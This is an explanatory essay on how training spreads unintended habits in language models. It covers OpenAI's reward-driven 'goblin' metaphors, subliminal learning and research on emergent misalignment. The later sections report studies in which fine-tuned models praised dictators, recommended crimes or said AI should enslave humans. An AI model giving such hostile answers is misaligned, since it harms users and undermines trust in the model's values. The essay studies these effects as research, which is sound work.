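OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the concentration alone doesn't show that reward was responsible. A playful prompt could lead a model to use creature metaphors even if it had never been rewarded for them, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may bring up goblins more often themselves.

The training records are better evidence. OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to compare responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

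Even a small advantage can have a large effect if training repeats it. In the earlier formula for training in rounds with a KL penalty, a reward of $r$ multiplies a response's probability by $e^{\eta r}$. As an illustration only, an average advantage of 0.1 with η = 1 would multiply the odds of a creature word by 2.7 over ten rounds, about the size of the rise after GPT-5.1.

The audit doesn't show whether the reward was for creatures or for playfulness. Responses that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. If so, goblins became common in the same way as the green balls in Sober's toy. One could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in finished responses and scoring them again.

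### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied this reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt. Yet as mentions rose in those responses during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. Shared parameters can produce this pattern, as in the calculation where rewarding a habit in algebra also multiplied its odds in chemistry.

The same proportional rise can add very different numbers of goblin mentions. If 7.8% of Nerdy responses and 0.1% of other responses mention goblins, doubling both rates adds 78 mentions per 1,000 responses in the first group and one per 1,000 in the second.

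Proportional growth also leaves the ratio between the two groups unchanged. So if the training samples resembled real conversations, the training that OpenAI tracked made goblins more common in both groups but did not make them 78 times as common under Nerdy as in the other group. In that case, the gap must have come mostly from the prompt, what Nerdy users talk about, or earlier training.

The habit could also spread when model outputs were reused as training data. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which rewarded responses contain the habit, the model produces more responses like them, and some of these become examples for supervised fine-tuning. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

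Training a model on its own responses doesn't necessarily make a habit more common. If the responses are a representative sample, goblins appear in the training data about as often as the model already mentions them. The habit grows if developers keep only the highest-scoring responses and those that mention goblins tend to score higher. It can also grow if developers use responses from one setting to train the model for another. For example, at the rates above, if one in ten fine-tuning examples comes from a Nerdy conversation with the prompt removed, goblins appear in 0.87% of the examples, nearly nine times the usual rate without the prompt.

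GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause. The model could have picked up the habit from the reward, older models' responses, or both. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

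Filtering out words may not remove everything that one model passes to another. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from apparently unrelated data. In the usual experiment, described in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers tell a teacher to love cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, train a student on its output, and ask the student about animals. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a direction in the teacher's internal activity. Students trained on data from a model pushed in that direction mentioned cats about 20 times as often as the original model did.

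It is unclear how far this applies outside such experiments. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), the effect does not occur when teacher and student come from different starting models, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* cites newer work in which it did, using questions on a wide range of subjects. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. OpenAI's account contains no evidence that goblins spread in this way.

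### Where the first goblins came from

OpenAI's evidence explains why mentions rose and why the habit appeared without the Nerdy prompt. It doesn't establish where the first creature metaphors came from, and OpenAI says the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1. The blogger Ace Linguist (2026) found "goblin" in a ChatGPT conversation from 27 March 2025, more than seven months before GPT-5.1 launched, but the conversation would no longer load, so it isn't clear which model was used or how the word came up.

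Pretraining text is a likely source of the goblin metaphors. Ace Linguist points to users of the social network Tumblr who call themselves goblins, as in "art goblin". Commenters on *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong from before OpenAI published its explanation, mention older technical uses of similar creatures. An early Unix manual described a gnome gathering the characters that a user types, and engineers used to blame mysterious faults on gremlins. The Nerdy prompt could also have made such metaphors more likely, and chance in sampling could have determined whether training rewarded a goblin or a gnome first.

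The LessWrong post also shows that a small test can easily miss a habit that depends on context. It reports asking several GPT models ten times each for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n". Without a system prompt, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did. No model mentioned goblins often when asked about fantasy and adventure. The post treats these results as evidence against reinforcement learning from human feedback as the cause. But the habit in OpenAI's models was using goblins as metaphors, and asking for a single word doesn't test that. Zero mentions in ten attempts are also compatible with a rate as high as 26%, by the formula for repeated failures.

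To find the source of the creature metaphors, OpenAI could sample saved versions of the model, starting with the base model, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and count metaphors instead of words. If the base model already used creature metaphors without the prompt, they came from pretraining. If it used them only with the prompt, the prompt elicited them. If they first appeared after fine-tuning, OpenAI would need records of who or what wrote each fine-tuning example. Dated rollouts with their scores would show how the first mentions of goblins were scored, and repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would show how much that reward contributed.

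*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly compared the base version of Meta's Llama with the version trained to follow instructions. It also shows why the samples must be large. With about two million tokens from each model, "radar" was 2,590% more common in the instruction-trained version, probably by chance.

Until such records are available, the goblin metaphors are best described as a case of spread. The models used the word before the first measured rise, and nothing suggests that they were ever unable to produce a playful metaphor about a goblin.

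### Hostile answers after training on insecure code

The goblins at least appeared in the responses that earned rewards. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on one narrow task leads to harmful behaviour that does not appear in the training examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the models then sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or said that AI should enslave humans.

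*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a control in which Betley and colleagues used nearly the same insecure code but changed the requests so that it appeared to be for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the effect, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter.

To measure the effect, a second language model rates each answer for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence; the coherence threshold excludes nonsense. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in 6% on a set of 48 questions they fixed in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports about 20% for GPT-4o and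 about 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

These rates are hard to compare across studies because they depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and can mix misalignment with a loss of ability (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). The paper compared eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently.

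The effect isn't limited to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Wrong advice on each subject made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was affected about as much, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing safety training.

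Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, using OpenAI's o3-mini and a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only a score, so it had no malicious text to copy. A version without safety training became considerably more misaligned than the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues suggest a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning.

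### Was the disposition already there?

Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, or *personas*, including malicious ones. A malicious persona makes bad advice more likely, so strengthening it reduces the loss on examples of bad advice. But the persona also affects answers on other subjects, so the model becomes broadly misaligned.

They used a sparse autoencoder, fitted to GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text, to find a candidate feature. It responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters and became more active in all the misaligned models. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity suppressed them. The feature's activity rose substantially when as little as 5% of the training examples were bad, although the measured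 rate of misaligned answers was still zero. As in the addition network, the internal change came before the measured change in behaviour.

Nadaf looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read identical responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The differences in its internal activity between the two prompts gave a small set of persona directions. After ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. Removing these directions throughout training reduced this to zero, while adding them to the original model raised its rate of misaligned answers to as high as 45.4%.

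But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it may have blocked learning in general, not just its spread to other subjects. Nadaf also got an unexpected result when trying to repeat the security-course control. Models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

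In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) intervened more selectively by setting a small group of weights to zero before fine-tuning. The models still learned the narrow behaviour but gave fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. Removing random weights didn't have this effect, and weights chosen using one subject often worked for another. The broad behaviour therefore relies partly on weights that were in place before fine-tuning. But choosing those weights required responses from a model that had already been through the harmful fine-tuning, much as finding a lottery ticket requires training the full network first.

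The origin of the persona is less certain. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activates similar features in four open models. They found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models pretrained on different mixtures of text about AI, and all of them became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning. If the persona comes from text, it probably doesn't depend on stories about AI in particular.

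Fine-tuning may cause part of the effect by making a model forget how its developers taught it to behave. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-rated ones caused some too, which a malicious persona doesn't easily explain. However, a model that had only forgotten its later training should resemble its pretrained version. Harmlessness scores for the fine-tuned and pretrained versions correlated at only about 0.3 across questions, so one explains about 9% of the variation in the other.

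Neither account fully explains why the model doesn't learn to give bad advice on only one subject. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites Soligo and colleagues, who argue that a general change is easier for the optimiser to find than a narrow one. The training method may also matter. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* finds that training on insecure code causes broad misalignment in its models only when the method limits how much fine-tuning can change the model.

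Repeated sampling provides only weak evidence about where a behaviour came from. Nadaf's model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts before fine-tuning, which puts its rate of such answers below 0.75% with 95% confidence. That result is still compatible with a rate of one in 200.

Changing the prompt without any training gives better evidence. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) gave models examples of harmful answers on a narrow subject. Some of the models gave misaligned answers on other subjects too when the prompt presented the examples as behaviour to continue, but none did when it presented them as material to consult. Since no parameters changed, those models could already behave this way. Adding a persona direction is weaker evidence, because it can put a model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce.

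Emergent misalignment therefore looks mainly like an existing disposition that fine-tuning made more likely. The link between that disposition and ordinary questions may be new, like the link between the tone and the bar in Dretske's rat. Good examples can weaken the link quickly. Wang and colleagues reduced the misaligned answers from their insecure-code model almost to zero with only 35 small training steps on correct code. But *Knowingly Wrong* also cites work in which general tests no longer detected the misalignment after later harmless training, while prompts that resembled the original training data still brought it out.

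### Explaining a behaviour without selection for it

Fine-tuning on bad advice explains why these models give hostile answers, since fine-tuning on good advice doesn't have the same effect. But training did not select for hostility. The examples contained no praise of dictators, and in the reinforcement learning version the grader scored wrong advice, not hostile opinions on other subjects. In Sober's toy, the green balls themselves passed through the holes, whereas the hostile answers were not among the outputs that training selected from. They became more likely because they depend on some of the same parameters as the advice that training favoured.

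The explanation for the goblin mentions depends on whether the Nerdy prompt was present. Under the prompt, responses that mentioned creatures tended to receive higher reward, whether or not the creatures were the reason. Without it, at least part of the rise in goblin mentions was a by-product of the reward given under the prompt. Once goblins appeared in the training examples, later fine-tuning could also teach the habit directly.

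If reward favours an unwanted habit, a developer can change the reward, but if the habit is a by-product, there may be no score to correct, and the developer has to find the training that produced it. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, presenting the insecure code as material for a security course removed most of the hostile answers, with almost no change to the code itself.
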